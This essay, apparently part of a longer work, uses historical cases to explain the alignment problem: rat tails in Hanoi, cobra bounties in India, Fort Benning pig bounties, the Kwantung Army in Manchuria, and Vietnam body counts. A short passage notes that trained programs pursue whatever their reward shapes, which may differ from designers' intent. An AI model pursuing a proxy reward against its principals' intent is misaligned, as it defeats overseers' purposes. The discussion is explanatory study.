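# When agents pursue goals their principals did not intend: the alignment problem in armies, bureaucracies and machines

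## What it means for a delegated goal to go wrong

The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting whoever or whatever acts on someone's behalf to pursue the goal that person intended. The name comes from artificial intelligence research, where engineers sometimes train a program to carry out a task and end up with one that pursues something else. The problem is far older than computers, though. Generals have it with their officers and shareholders with their managers, and economists study it as the principal–agent problem. In each case, one party wants a result but can neither watch everything nor specify everything in advance, and the party doing the work has some freedom in how to do it.

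Most delegations go well enough that nobody writes about them. The French colonial administration's attempt to rid Hanoi of rats in 1902 went badly and left an odd set of records.

### The Hanoi rat bounty

The administration had recently built a modern sewer network in Hanoi's French Quarter. Brown rats, which had come from China on ships and trains, settled in it, and French residents reported rats climbing out of their toilets. Bubonic plague was spreading out of southern China along the new steamship and rail routes, and researchers had just traced its transmission to rats and their fleas. In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, an interview with Franceschini about his book of the same name, the historian Michael Vann, who reconstructed the episode from colonial archives, described the officials' panic. So the administration's goal was to keep plague out of the city, above all out of French homes,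 and killing rats was a means to that goal.

Vann's accounts differ on what came next. In the Franceschini interview, Vietnamese sewer workers refused to hunt rats and went on strike, and the city then offered a bounty to the public. On the economics radio programme Freakonomics, Vann and the producer Katherine Wells said that hired exterminators went down into the sewers, and that the city offered the bounty only after their kills made no visible difference. Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902* gives the same sequence of events.

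Vann started with an archive file of about a hundred identical printed sheets, which gave daily totals of rats reported killed in two city districts from about April to July 1902. The totals began at a few hundred, reached 7,442 on 19 May and the famous 20,114 on 12 June, then fell to a few dozen, and the last sheet shows none. Nothing in the file explains the figures. If the hired hunters came before the bounty, the figures mostly count carcasses from the sewers, and we can learn little from them about how many tails the public handed in. If the bounty was already running in April, as Franceschini has it, they may include some tails.

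The bounty paid one cent for each rat tail. Officials asked for tails because nobody wanted thousands of dead rats at city hall, as Vann explained to Gilbert (2018) in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*. Tails arrived in great numbers and the scheme looked like a success. After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails. People had been cutting off the tails and letting the rats go so that they could breed more. A health official inspecting a village just beyond the city limits found a farm where people raised rats for the bounty. The authorities also uncovered a trade that brought rats and other rodents into Hanoi from all over Tonkin, in northern Vietnam. The administration gave up on the scheme and relied on quarantining the sick, burning houses and seizing corpses, measures that it came to consider more effective and that residents hated.

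The bounty may have left Hanoi with more rats than before. Vann told Saigoneer that the French were furious at having paid for an increase, and Felton (2021), in *The Great Rat Massacre Of 1902*, writes that the rat population exploded and that plague cases appeared the next year. The daily sheets don't show whether the population grew, because they count only dead animals. The plague cases don't show it either, because plague was already on its way by ship and rail regardless of the bounty. It is safer to conclude only that the administration paid for the tails of rats that were still alive, and of rats that would never have existed, or never have come to Hanoi, without the payment.

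In this case, the administration was the *principal*, the party that hands over a task. The residents who took up the offer were *agents*, the parties that carry out a task with some freedom of choice. The principal's *intent* is what it wants the delegation to achieve, whether or not it puts this into words. Here the intent was a city without plague. An agent's *goal* is what its behaviour reliably steers towards, which for the rat farmers was evidently income. A *proxy measure* is something countable that stands in for what the principal cares about, as a tail did for a dead rat.

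The residents also had a *conflict of interest*, meaning that they stood to gain from something the principal did not want, since a living rat could breed and produce more tails. They could act on it because the clerk at the counter saw the tails but not how they were removed. Conduct by the agent that the principal cannot observe is called *hidden action*.

### Was the measure at fault, or the aim?

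It is tempting to conclude that the officials chose a stupid measure. Before the bounty, though, a severed tail was excellent evidence of a dead rat, because nobody had a reason to go around cutting tails off live ones. The payment created the reason. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, open with Hanoi and build a general account on cases like it. Whenever people attach incentives to an imperfect proxy, they argue, pressure arises that makes it a worse guide to the underlying goal. They call this proxy failure, and add that it is often only partial. (The models behind it belong with the economics and mathematics of delegation.)

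A social-psychology commentary on their article disputes the example, arguing that the trouble lay in the aim of installing an idealised France in a tropical city, not in using dead rats as a proxy. French sewers were perfect breeding grounds for rats in that climate, and no way of counting carcasses would have changed that. The commentary sees the residents who gamed the bounty as getting everyone through a situation whose rules nobody could satisfy, rather than coldly maximising their income. It cites an experiment in which people could earn money by misreporting a coin flip. They cheated when the experimenter's instructions struck them as an arbitrary imposition, but not when the instructions were clear and the procedure fair.

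Part of this argument is persuasive. If hired men did kill as many as 20,000 rats in a day without noticeably reducing the population, as Vann describes, then eradication was out of reach before the bounty on tails began. Saigoneer's figure of 35 to 70 offspring a year from a single pair explains why.

The aim was probably unreachable, which would explain why the campaign failed but not how it failed. If the city had insisted on whole carcasses, nobody could have collected the bounty on a rat and also kept it for breeding, though farming and smuggling rats would still have paid. If it had instead paid for a fall in the number of live rats in a given stretch of sewer, farming rats for the bounty would have been pointless too. The choice of measure therefore also did damage.

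The evidence about the residents' motives is thin, and a coin-flip experiment cannot establish what those motives were. Vann sees the rat farms as a colonised people outwitting a colonial state, the commentary describes them as a way of coping, and an economist will see them as a business. French accounts are plentiful but Vietnamese ones are scarce, so Vann had to work partly from police reports and nationalist poems.

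### The cobras of Delhi

A better-known story about cobras illustrates the same point. Supposedly, the British in Delhi offered a bounty for dead cobras, and residents bred cobras to collect it. When the government cancelled the bounty, the breeders released their worthless snakes, leaving the city with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after this story in 2001. Vann told Freakonomics that he would prefer "rat effect", and the evidence for the rat story is stronger.

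The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) found little historical support for the Delhi episode. *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Indian snake-rescue organisation Friends of Snakes Society, traces the rumour through newspapers and government files. The Madras government did pay bounties for venomous snakes from 1872, and the number killed each month rose from 74 to 425,057 within a year. In May 1873 the government halved the rate and paid it only for cobras, apparently because of the cost. A newspaper reporting the change mentioned an allegation that people bred cobras for the reward, but doubted it because there was so much scrubland where people could catch wild ones.

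In 1877 the Bombay government declined to raise its snake-killing rewards because it said this would encourage breeding, but it cited no cases. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society, whose secretary called breeding in confinement "highly improbable". He said the rumour probably came from villagers who kept the snake eggs they found until they hatched, so that they could claim rewards for any venomous young. He thought the government should encourage this practice, which served the bounty's purpose of removing venomous snakes even though it looked like a racket.

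The society found no documented breeding operation and no prosecution. It has a stake in the matter because it regards the story as a colonial slur, and the lack of a prosecution does not prove that nobody bred cobras. But the society quotes dated documents, while people usually tell the Delhi story without naming any official.

In 1873 Dr Edward Nicholson ran a trial of cobra rewards in Bangalore, which the British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012) recounts from India Office records. At eight annas a cobra, one group of villages sent in bags of up to twenty at a time; when Nicholson cut the rate to three annas, the supply dropped sharply. He concluded that a low reward would not noticeably reduce the cobra population, and that a high one would lead people to fetch cobras from far away and keep them alive until they could sell them. Administrators in India therefore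 understood the problem thirty years before Hanoi, but the evidence that it actually occurred in India is poor.

### Five stages

A delegated goal usually passes through five stages between what a principal wants and what happens, and it can go wrong at any of them.

| Stage | What it is | A break |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What the principal wants to achieve | A city sets out to kill every rat in sewers where rats breed faster than anyone can kill them. |
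| Statement | The order, rule or contract that puts the intent into words | A city wants less driving and bars each car on certain days by its number plate, so families buy a second car. |
| Measure | The countable thing by which the principal judges success | Officials want dead rats and count tails. |
| The agent's own goal | What the agent's behaviour steers towards | A resident wants income, and a rat that can breed is worth more alive. |
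| Action | What the agent does in the conditions it meets | A hunter who sincerely wants fewer wild pigs puts out so much bait that the herd grows. |

The number-plate case comes from Bogotá. Freakonomics reported it with the help of a university teacher there who had bought two cars for this purpose and said everyone was doing the same. People who bought a second car obeyed the rule as written, so the fault lay in its wording, which did not capture what the city wanted. In Mexico City, which had a similar scheme, total driving went up.

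It is useful to tell the stages apart because a repair at one does little for a fault at another. A tamper-proof way of counting dead rats would not have made eradication possible. Rewording an order helps if the agent misread it, but hardly at all if the agent understood it and wanted something else. Replacing a dishonest agent with an honest one under the same bad measure only slows the trouble down, since the honest agent still has to meet the count.

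The stages also overlap. In Hanoi, both the measure and the agents' own goal were at fault, and each made the other worse. The residents' interest in money would have been harmless if killing rats had been the only way to earn it. Sometimes the measure becomes the agent's goal, as when an office treats its own statistics as the purpose of its work (sociologists call this goal displacement). A fault can also go unnoticed for a long time, as in Hanoi, where the count of tails seemed to match the count of dead rats for three months.

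### Bad results that are not misalignment

Misalignment is a difference between the goal a capable agent pursues and the goal its principal intended. This definition excludes many failures, and the boundary is sometimes hard to draw. A second bounty helps to draw it, because someone independent was counting the animals.

In 2007 the US Army base at Fort Benning, Georgia, began paying hunters $40 for the tail of each wild pig they killed. The army asked Robert Holtfreter, an Auburn University doctoral student who was tracking and trapping pigs on the base, to monitor the scheme. He estimated that there were about 1,000 pigs when the scheme began. A year and a half later, hunters had claimed more than 1,000 kills, but the density of pigs had risen. Freakonomics reported several reasons. Some hunters' forms listed kills that Holtfreter considered impossible, and local meat processors said people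 had called looking for spare tails. A drought had just ended, so there was more food in the woods. The base had also been giving hunters free cafeteria waste as bait. The bounty ended after three years, having cost about $125,000.

The first example, the bait, looks like *incompetence*, meaning that the agent wants what the principal wants and does it badly. Hunters would find fifteen or twenty pigs at the food, shoot three or four, and leave the rest well fed and warier of the sound of tyres on gravel. But a man who enjoys hunting and earns $40 a tail does not obviously lose by a larger herd next season, and someone secretly farming the pigs would have done the same. Watching him put out the food cannot show which he is, but explaining the problem to him might. If he simply made a mistake, he will usually change his method, but if he wants the herd, he will tend to agree politely and then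 find another way of keeping it fed.

*Accident* means that the agent acts sensibly but outside events spoil the result. The end of the drought would have raised the number of pigs under any policy. It is hard to tell how much each cause contributed, because cheating, bait and rain all pushed the figures the same way at the same time. Nobody knows how many of the tails came from outside the base, though most people Wells spoke to there did not think the cheating was widespread. It is fair to say that the bounty failed, but the evidence falls well short of showing that the hunters subverted it.

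The third distinction is between a delegated goal going wrong and the faithful execution of a bad order, where the agent does what a cruel or foolish principal intended. Vann told Saigoneer that when plague measures replaced the rat bounty in Hanoi, men surrounded one house with a pit of lye and set the house on fire to kill the rats inside. If the administration wanted this done, the men were aligned with their principal, and whatever was wrong lay in the principal's intent.

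An agent who follows his instructions to the letter, knowing that they defeat their purpose, is an awkward case. Suppose a clerk at the Hanoi counter has seen the tailless rats, understands what they mean, and keeps paying a cent a tail because those are his instructions. He is neither corrupt nor incompetent, but his goal (follow the procedure) differs from the principal's intent (stop the plague), so by the definition he is misaligned, if only slightly. Many people will resist that verdict, and they have a point, because an administration in which every clerk overrode the rules on his own reading of their purpose would have other problems. The clerk should probably tell his superior what he has seen.

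### How a program can have a goal

All the agents so far have been people, who we assume have wants. The definition of a goal as what behaviour *reliably steers towards* is meant to justify using the same words for a computer program, without implying that the program is conscious or feels desire.

"Reliably" is the most important word here. A stone rolling downhill ends up at the bottom, but a wall will stop it. A chess program adjusts to each opponent's moves and, if one line of attack is blocked, finds another way to reach checkmate. We can therefore test for a goal by changing the starting point, adding an obstacle, and seeing whether the behaviour still tends towards the same result. If it does, saying "the program's goal is checkmate" is useful because it lets us predict moves nobody has seen yet, which a list of past moves would not.

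Systems can pass this test to different degrees. A thermostat passes because it returns a room to the set temperature after someone opens a window, but only weakly, because it has just one way of doing this. Other programs may pursue different outcomes under different conditions, in which case there may be no single goal to report, and it is better to say so than to pick one.

A harder limit is that any stretch of behaviour fits more than one goal. In the first week of the bounty, a rat-catcher who wants to protect the neighbourhood from plague and one who wants the money both kill rats and hand in tails, so watching them will not tell them apart. Their behaviour differs only once the second notices that he can cut the tail off a live rat just as easily. The problem is acute with trained programs, because their designers do not write a goal into them. They choose a *reward*, a score for the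 program's behaviour, and training adjusts the program until it scores well. A high score does not settle what the program will pursue in a new situation, so the designers have to find that out by observing it.

### What a principal says, means and ought to want

"Doing what the principal wants" can mean doing what the principal *said*, what it *meant*, or what would be *good for it*, and these can differ. In Hanoi the administration said that it would pay one cent for a rat's tail. It meant to get rid of the rats, and beyond that to stop the plague. Perhaps something it had not thought of asking for would have been good for it, such as sewers that rats could not enter from outside.

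The interests of the rest of the city were different again. About nine in ten of Hanoi's people lived in the third of the city that the new infrastructure barely reached, Vann told Franceschini; most of them fetched water from public fountains, while French villas had taps and flush toilets. A perfectly aligned agent of the administration would have hunted rats in the French sewers without improving the water supply for most residents.

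So calling an agent aligned describes its relation to a particular principal, not whether the result is good. The rat farmers were badly misaligned with the colonial administration, but that does not mean they did wrong, and Vann rather admires them.

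## The Kwantung Army's seizure of Manchuria, 1931

In 1931, staff officers of the Kwantung Army, Japan's garrison in southern Manchuria (now north-eastern China), started a war with China that they knew their government did not want. The officers were under military discipline, whereas the Hanoi residents who farmed rats owed the French administration no obedience. Within six months the army had taken a region of about 985,000 square kilometres and 30 million people.

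### The army and its orders

Japan had won a lease on the tip of the Liaodong peninsula, along with the South Manchuria Railway running north from it, by defeating Russia in 1905. The Kwantung Army guarded both with about 10,400 men. Zhang Xueliang, a Chinese warlord with roughly 250,000 troops, ruled the rest of Manchuria and had moved closer to the Nationalist government in Nanjing. In Tokyo, Prime Minister Wakatsuki Reijirō and Foreign Minister Shidehara Kijūrō wanted to keep the existing borders and settle disputes by negotiation.

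Lieutenant Colonel Ishiwara Kanji, on the Kwantung Army's staff, expected a final war between Japan and the United States, as Hattori recounts in *Japanese Diplomacy and East Asian International Politics, 1918–1931*, and he wanted Manchuria's resources for it. In July 1929 he and Colonel Itagaki Seishirō began planning an invasion. According to Nicholas Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion*, a study of conquests that no capital ordered, each operation would set off the next, so that nobody could easily halt the invasion once it had begun. They needed only an incident to start it, and in May 1931 Ishiwara said that the army could stage one and "force the nation to go along".

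In June 1931, army headquarters in Tokyo drafted a policy paper, which Ian Nish translates in *The Mukden Incident and After*. Headquarters, too, accepted that military action might come eventually, but the Kwantung Army was to stay cautious for about a year, until the spring of 1932, while the government won understanding at home and abroad.

### From the first warnings to the explosion

The plotters kept their secret badly. On 4 September the Foreign Ministry received a telegram about a plot among young officers, and on 11 September the emperor questioned the war minister, General Minami Jirō, about discipline. Four days later Hayashi Kyūjirō, the Japanese consul-general in Mukden (now Shenyang), reported that the army was assembling troops and bringing out munitions. Shidehara protested to Minami, and the army sent Major General Tatekawa Yoshitsugu of the General Staff to Manchuria to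 stop any plot.

An accomplice at headquarters cabled the plotters that Tatekawa was on his way and advised them to strike before he arrived, so as not to implicate him. They moved the date from 27 September to the 18th, the day he was due.

*Japanese Aggression Against China*, a chapter of the judgment of the Allied court that tried Japan's wartime leaders in Tokyo (the IMTFE), gives the fullest hour-by-hour record of that day. Tatekawa reached Mukden at one in the afternoon, and Itagaki dined with him at an inn. According to Itagaki, the general complained that he was tired, mentioned that his superiors were worried about the young officers' conduct, and agreed to leave business until the morning. Itagaki then went to the Special Service Office, the army's local intelligence post, and arrived at about nine.

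At around 10.20 p.m. a charge that a Kwantung Army lieutenant had laid exploded on the railway just north of the city. It did so little damage that the southbound train passed over the spot and arrived on time. The army blamed Chinese soldiers, and at 11.30 it attacked the nearby barracks of a Chinese brigade. Zhang had ordered the brigade's 10,000 men not to resist any provocation. By the Japanese count, the attackers lost two men and buried 320 Chinese soldiers. Another regiment attacked the walled city at the same hour.

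Japanese diplomats tried to stop the fighting. Consul Morishima went to the Special Service Office and argued for negotiation. Itagaki asked whether the consulate meant to interfere with the right of military command, and a major drew his sword. Hayashi telephoned Itagaki several times that night to say that the Chinese would not resist, but he also failed. Many armies let officers depart from their orders to achieve what the orders were meant to achieve. The Kwantung Army officers relied on a doctrine that let the army decide for itself in an emergency, but they had created the emergency themselves.

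The Kwantung Army's commander, General Honjō Shigeru, was at Port Arthur, far to the south, and got his first news of the fighting from a newspaper agency at about eleven. When his staff urged him to commit the whole force, he agreed. How much he had known beforehand is unclear. The IMTFE found that a company commander at the mining town of Fushun already had orders from Honjō for an "emergency" on the 18th, and had worried that no night train was standing by.

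### The cabinet's response

Minami telephoned Wakatsuki between six and seven on the morning of 19 September. He told the cabinet that the troops had acted in self-defence. Shidehara's ministry had better information, and the cabinet heard its reports, including one that the Fushun garrison had asked the railway for carriages before the explosion. Hattori's biography of Shidehara, *Japan at War and Peace*, quotes him as saying that the incident looked almost as though the military had planned it. Minami could not get the cabinet to agree to send reinforcements from the Japanese army in Korea. The ministers adopted a policy they called non-expansion, meaning that the army should contain the fighting and settle it quickly.

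The emperor endorsed this policy in the early afternoon. He added that the army should stop as soon as it was in an advantageous position, which left the army to decide when that was. Minami sent the cabinet's orders at six in the evening. By then the Kwantung Army held both Mukden and Changchun, the railway's northern terminus. That night Wakatsuki asked a group of court officials how he might control the army, and they suggested only that he hold a cabinet meeting every day.

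At these meetings Minami reported that the troops had needed to go a little further for tactical reasons. Wakatsuki later testified that Minami showed him maps marked with a line the army would not cross, and that the army crossed it almost every day.

On 21 September the Kwantung Army moved into Jilin. The same day, the commander in Korea sent a brigade of 4,000 men with artillery over the Yalu River into Manchuria. Regulations required the emperor's sanction for any operation outside Korea, and he had not given it. The next day the cabinet voted to pay the brigade's expenses, and the sanction followed later. "Now that it has happened, I suppose it simply cannot be helped," Wakatsuki remarked. Refusing the money would presumably have left 4,000 soldiers without supplies in the middle of a conflict. But by paying, the cabinet approved the reinforcement it had declined to order three days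 earlier. The Press Association's *War in Manchuria*, a wire report from Tokyo dated 23 September, described the operations as apparently independent of the government, which had by then granted them funds.

On 24 September the Japanese government assured the United States that it had no territorial designs on Manchuria. On 8 October the Kwantung Army bombed Jinzhou, far from the railway, and the next day the cabinet decided that troops would withdraw only once China had made concessions on boycotts and railways. Some General Staff officers thought even this government too weak and planned a coup for later that month, but it never took place. In mid-November Wakatsuki and Shidehara opposed an attack on the northern city of Qiqihar, then accepted a compromise in which the army would set up a puppet government there and leave. Hattori dates Shidehara's acceptance of a puppet state to this bargain.

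According to the National Diet Library's *Manchurian Incident of 1931*, the cabinet fell in December over an attempt to form a coalition that would find a way out of the crisis. A government friendlier to expansion took over, and the army's puppet state of Manchukuo was founded on 1 March 1932. Japan recognised it that year and left the League of Nations in 1933.

### Why Tokyo could not undo it

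Distance mattered more through its effect on what each side saw than through delays in communication. When a Russian explorer annexed the Amur basin on his own initiative in 1850, Saint Petersburg needed at least five months to exchange letters with him, but Tokyo could send the Kwantung Army an order within a day, and did. Anderson contrasts a "view from the capital", which takes in trade, treaties and the other great powers, with a "view from the frontier", where an officer answers for one strip of territory and meets hostility there daily. Shidehara had to worry about sanctions, which Ishiwara could ignore.

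The army also controlled much of the information. Japan's consulates in Manchuria had few staff and often relied on army sources, and the railway's managers sympathised with the army and slanted their reports in its favour. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the cabinet was not badly informed. Hayashi told Tokyo on 19 September that the army had planned the whole incident, and Shidehara more or less said so in cabinet that day.

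The ministers had no way to act on what they knew. Under the constitution of 1889, the army answered to the emperor, not to the cabinet. The war minister needed the military's approval, and his resignation could bring the government down. A prime minister who confronted the army therefore risked losing office before he had changed anything in Manchuria.

Anderson argues in *Inadvertent Expansion* that an unauthorised seizure creates its own reasons for keeping the territory: the state has already committed resources to it, the public applauds, and withdrawal looks like a national humiliation. These pressures are strong, but a government can resist them. Italian leaders faced similar ones in 1919 and 1920, when Italians seized the Adriatic port of Fiume without authority, and they refused to take it because of the international danger. Tokyo's ministers also feared such dangers, above all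 a Soviet attack. But Zhang's armies did not fight, the Soviet Union stayed out and the other powers did little. The seizure of Manchuria was therefore not necessarily irreversible, but giving the territory back would have been politically damaging at home, and as the international risk shrank over the first few weeks, the ministers had less and less reason to accept that damage.

### Feaver's model of obedience

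In *Armed Servants* (2003), Peter Feaver treats a civilian government as a principal and its armed forces as its agent. He argues that whether soldiers obey depends on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish them if they don't. He calls it "working" when an officer does what the civilians want and "shirking" when the officer doesn't, so the conquest of Manchuria would count as shirking.

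In its simplest form the model is a comparison. Let *G* be what the officer gains by going his own way instead of obeying, *d* the chance that his superiors find out, and *P* the punishment he then expects. He obeys when

*G* < *d* × *P*.

The expected punishment *P* is the probability that superiors who know what the agent did will punish him, multiplied by the severity of the punishment. Suppose a sentry values a nap at 10, has a one-in-two chance of being discovered, and faces a penalty worth 30. If his officers punish every sleeper they discover, his expected loss from napping is 15, so he stays awake. If they punish only one in five, it falls to 3 and he sleeps.

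For Ishiwara, *G* was enormous because he believed that Japan's survival in a coming war depended on Manchuria. He therefore saw the gain as the nation's as much as his own. Any resulting harm, such as sanctions or a Soviet attack, would fall mainly on the country as a whole. Economists call this moral hazard, in which someone takes larger risks because others will bear the losses.

The chance of detection, *d*, was close to one, because nobody can hide an invasion and Tokyo had hints of this one weeks in advance. The plotters could hide only who had laid the explosive, and only for a while, although a year later the emperor was still asking whether the incident had been a Japanese plot.

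The officers had good evidence that *P* was small. On 4 June 1928 Colonel Kōmoto Daisaku of the Kwantung Army had blown up the train of Zhang Zuolin, Zhang Xueliang's father and his predecessor as ruler of Manchuria, against the policy of Prime Minister Tanaka Giichi. Tanaka got the emperor's permission to court-martial those responsible, but the war minister then encouraged the General Staff to object, and it argued that a trial would expose military secrets. No court-martial followed, and in July 1929 Tanaka's cabinet resigned, in large part because his attempt to punish the killers had turned the army against him. Kōmoto fared better than Tanaka. He left the army and later became a director of the South Manchuria Railway. By his own postwar statement, he passed secret funds to the 1931 plotters, and on the day after the 1931 explosion he was in Seoul urging the army in Korea to cross the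 border.

The disobedience of 1928 was part of a longer pattern. Orbach's *Curse on this country* calls the Japanese army one of the most disobedient in the world, and Godart's (2019) review follows the book's chain of unauthorised acts from an expedition to Taiwan in 1874 to the rebellion of February 1936. Later events bore out the plotters' expectations, as Ishiwara became a section chief in the General Staff in 1935 and Itagaki became war minister in 1938. Itagaki was eventually hanged for his part in Japan's wars, but an Allied court sentenced him.

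Because the model multiplies its terms, a *P* near zero makes *d* almost irrelevant, which is why most of what Tokyo tried failed. The emperor's questions and the daily cabinet meetings gathered information, but the ministers already knew enough. The weakness also appeared outside Japan. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) examines when American civilians punish military leaders for insubordination, with Douglas MacArthur's conduct in the Korean War as one of its two cases.

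The model fits 1931 well, perhaps too easily, since we mostly infer what the officers expected from what they did. But it does not easily explain why they brought the date forward by nine days when they learned that Tokyo had discovered the plot. If they had feared only punishment afterwards, haste would have gained them nothing, because Tokyo was certain to find out anyway. They apparently feared that somebody would arrive in time to stop them. Early detection therefore matters more than the formula implies, provided that the person who arrives is willing to act. The punishment also depended on the outcome. If the Soviet army had crossed the border, Ishiwara might well have faced a court-martial, so he was gambling on success as well as on lenience.

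### Which Tokyo did they disobey?

The IMTFE judges saw something closer to a conspiracy within the army, in both Tokyo and Manchuria, than to a reckless field army acting against a cautious government. They found that Minami had shielded the Kwantung Army from the cabinet, and noted that he admitted after the surrender that he had favoured its action. They named Tatekawa, the envoy sent to stop the plot, as its leader in Tokyo. He had told a friend that he had no wish to interfere and let himself be lured to the inn, where geisha entertained him while he listened to the gunfire. The accomplice's cable is consistent with this finding, since it treats Tatekawa as a man to protect.

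This evidence calls for some caution, because the judges were trying Minami and others for planning aggressive war, and a general may well claim a share in a success after the event. Nish thinks nobody can know what Tatekawa really felt. In Anderson's account, Tatekawa simply passed out at dinner, and Minami was more hawkish than his colleagues but worried about discipline and bound by the emperor's wishes. Nish's view is probably the best. He thinks the Kwantung Army and the high command had similar long-term aims but differed over timing and over how much foreign opinion mattered. The June policy paper supports him, since headquarters was preparing for a possible use of force in 1932, the year after the Kwantung Army acted.

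The Kwantung Army's seizure of Manchuria is hard to fit to the definition of misalignment as a gap between an agent's goal and its principal's intent, because that definition assumes that the principal has one intent. The Kwantung Army had several principals, and an agent in that position can nearly always find one whose wishes match its own. The cabinet was wholly opposed to the seizure, the General Staff wanted it delayed by some months, and the officers in Tokyo who helped with the plot wanted almost exactly what the Kwantung Army did.

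The army disobeyed even the principal it recognised, the emperor. The officers' best defence is that the constitution put them under him, so the cabinet's policy did not bind them. But he had approved non-expansion on the first afternoon, and two days later the army in Korea crossed the border without the sanction that only he could give.

Formal authority did not give anyone control, though. The cabinet could detect disobedience, but only the army could punish it, and Minami, who passed the cabinet's orders to the field, sympathised with the men ignoring them. A division among the principals thus lowers *P* even when all of them know about the disobedience.

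The division also ended in the agents' favour. By March 1932 Tokyo had a government that could accept Manchukuo, and the Kwantung Army and its principal were in fair agreement. They agreed because the army had helped to bring down the ministers who objected. If that counted as alignment, so would the behaviour of any agent strong enough to replace its principal with a more agreeable one. Alignment should instead be measured against what the principal wanted before the agent acted, and on 18 September 1931 the cabinet wanted to negotiate.

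## Body counts in the Vietnam War

The Kwantung Army's officers started a war that their government did not want. American officers in Vietnam, by contrast, mostly did what their superiors asked, and their superiors often asked for a count of enemy dead. Headquarters wanted the count to find out how the war was going. Within a year or so, it was influencing where and how units fought, and some officers were making up their counts.

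### A war without front lines

The United States sent combat units to South Vietnam in 1965 to keep a non-communist government in power. They fought against regiments of the North Vietnamese Army and against the Viet Cong, southern communist forces that ranged from divisions to part-time village guerrillas. General William Westmoreland, who led the American headquarters in Saigon, the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), had to tell Washington whether his forces were winning.

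In Normandy in 1944, a general could tell from a map whether he was winning. In *No Sure Victory*, a history of how the army tried to measure the Vietnam War, Daddis (2009) explains that a map no longer helped because American troops could take almost any piece of ground, but the enemy came back when they left. In Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, 21 American and South Vietnamese battalions fought a Viet Cong division near the Cambodian border and reported 1,016 enemy casualties. The division stopped fighting when it chose to, withdrew towards Cambodia and returned once the Americans had gone.

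Westmoreland's strategy was *attrition*, which means wearing an army down faster than it can replace its losses. Suppose the enemy adds *R* soldiers a month, by recruiting in the South and sending men down from the North, and loses *L*. Its strength changes by *R* − *L* each month, and the *crossover point* comes when *L* rises above *R*. An army of 250,000 that adds 10,000 men a month will grow by 36,000 in a year if it loses 7,000 a month, and shrink by 36,000 if it loses 13,000. If it keeps shrinking, it must eventually give up or collapse.

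In February 1966, at a conference in Honolulu, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk set Westmoreland six goals for the year. Several concerned *pacification*, the work of bringing villages under the government's protection and winning their people over. These included raising the population living in secure areas by ten per cent and opening more roads. Another goal was to be destroying enemy forces, by the end of the year, as fast as the enemy could put men into the field. Westmoreland gave this goal priority. He compared the guerrillas to termites eating away at a house and the regular units to "bully boys" waiting outside with crowbars, and thought nobody could deal with the termites until someone had driven off the bully boys.

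MACV wanted to know *L* so that it could tell whether *L* had overtaken *R*, and its chief intelligence officer concluded that somebody had to count the bodies. The measure was sensible given the strategy, but it was two steps away from what Washington wanted. Dead soldiers were a proxy for a weakening enemy, and weakening the enemy was only a means to a South Vietnam that could survive.

The first big battle also made the body count attractive. In November 1965, in the Ia Drang valley, an American battalion held off a much larger North Vietnamese force. It counted 634 enemy dead and estimated another 1,215, against 75 Americans killed. MACV did not publicise the losses of a second battalion, which had 151 men killed in an ambush nearby. Westmoreland called the battle an "unprecedented victory". The army's chief of staff, Harold K. Johnson, had doubts, but according to Daddis the battle gave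 other officers a standard to match.

### From the platoon to Saigon

Soldiers counted the dead after their own fights and reported the figure up through battalion, brigade and division. MACV's 1966 rules allowed them to count men of fighting age, and others known to have carried arms, but not "probable" kills. In practice the rules were hard to apply. Philip Caputo, a marine lieutenant, remembered the rule of thumb that anyone dead and Vietnamese was Viet Cong. Artillery often left no countable bodies, so units sometimes counted canteens instead. Soldiers rarely marked the corpses, so two units could count the same one.

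MACV then raised the total to allow for wounded men who would die later or never fight again. According to *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a scholarly history of the war, headquarters added 28 enemy soldiers for every hundred known dead, and 35 by 1967. Each invented body therefore added more than one soldier to the estimate of enemy losses.

Officers reported the body counts by which their superiors judged them. When McNamara visited one division in October 1966, he expressed displeasure that its count was lower than another's. An infantry division commander told his principal subordinates that a unit that fights without getting a body count is usually not pushing hard enough. The 25th Infantry Division ran a contest called "Best of the Pack", in which a platoon earned 10 points for each "possible" body and 200 for a captured radio. It lost 500 points for each of its own men killed,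 so 50 "possible" bodies offset the penalty for one American death.

Almost nobody could check the body counts. The Systems Analysis office in McNamara's Pentagon saw that there was no penalty for overstating enemy losses, but that a low figure could lead to awkward questions about why so many Americans had died for so little. In terms of Feaver's model of obedience, the chance of detection and the expected punishment were both close to zero, and honest reporting could bring trouble.

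Norman Schwarzkopf, who later commanded American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, described how battalion commanders were pressed for body counts. Someone would radio after a battle to ask for the count. The commander would say he didn't know it, the caller would tell him to make one up, and the commander would eventually say 250 to get rid of him. Headquarters sometimes announced a figure before receiving one from the field. In late 1965, during the siege of an American Special Forces camp, MACV's chief of staff wanted a figure for a briefing. Major Charles Beckwith, the camp's commander, replied that his men had not yet been outside the camp's perimeter. By the time he reported forty enemy casualties, headquarters in Saigon had announced about two hundred.

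Soldiers also had motives for killing that nobody in Saigon had planned. Most patrols were long marches on which nothing happened, and a kill gave the men something to show for the effort. Some compared a kill to scoring in football, and others wanted to avenge a friend.

Body counts could mislead honest officers too. Colonel Donald Seibert's brigade in the 9th Infantry Division did not report high counts, and although his division commander did not press him unduly, Seibert began to wonder whether his units were too cautious or his intelligence was bad. He reviewed his operations and decided that his battalions were doing their job of protecting the local area and that the enemy was avoiding them. A low count could mean idleness or successful protection, and a superior could not tell which from the figure alone.

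### Why pacification lost

American soldiers usually served a year in Vietnam, and officers generally commanded units in the field for six or twelve months. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, argues that the body count was the one number a commander could reliably raise in so short a time. An aggressive commander could raise it within a week, whereas building support for the South Vietnamese government took years, and any credit would go to a successor.

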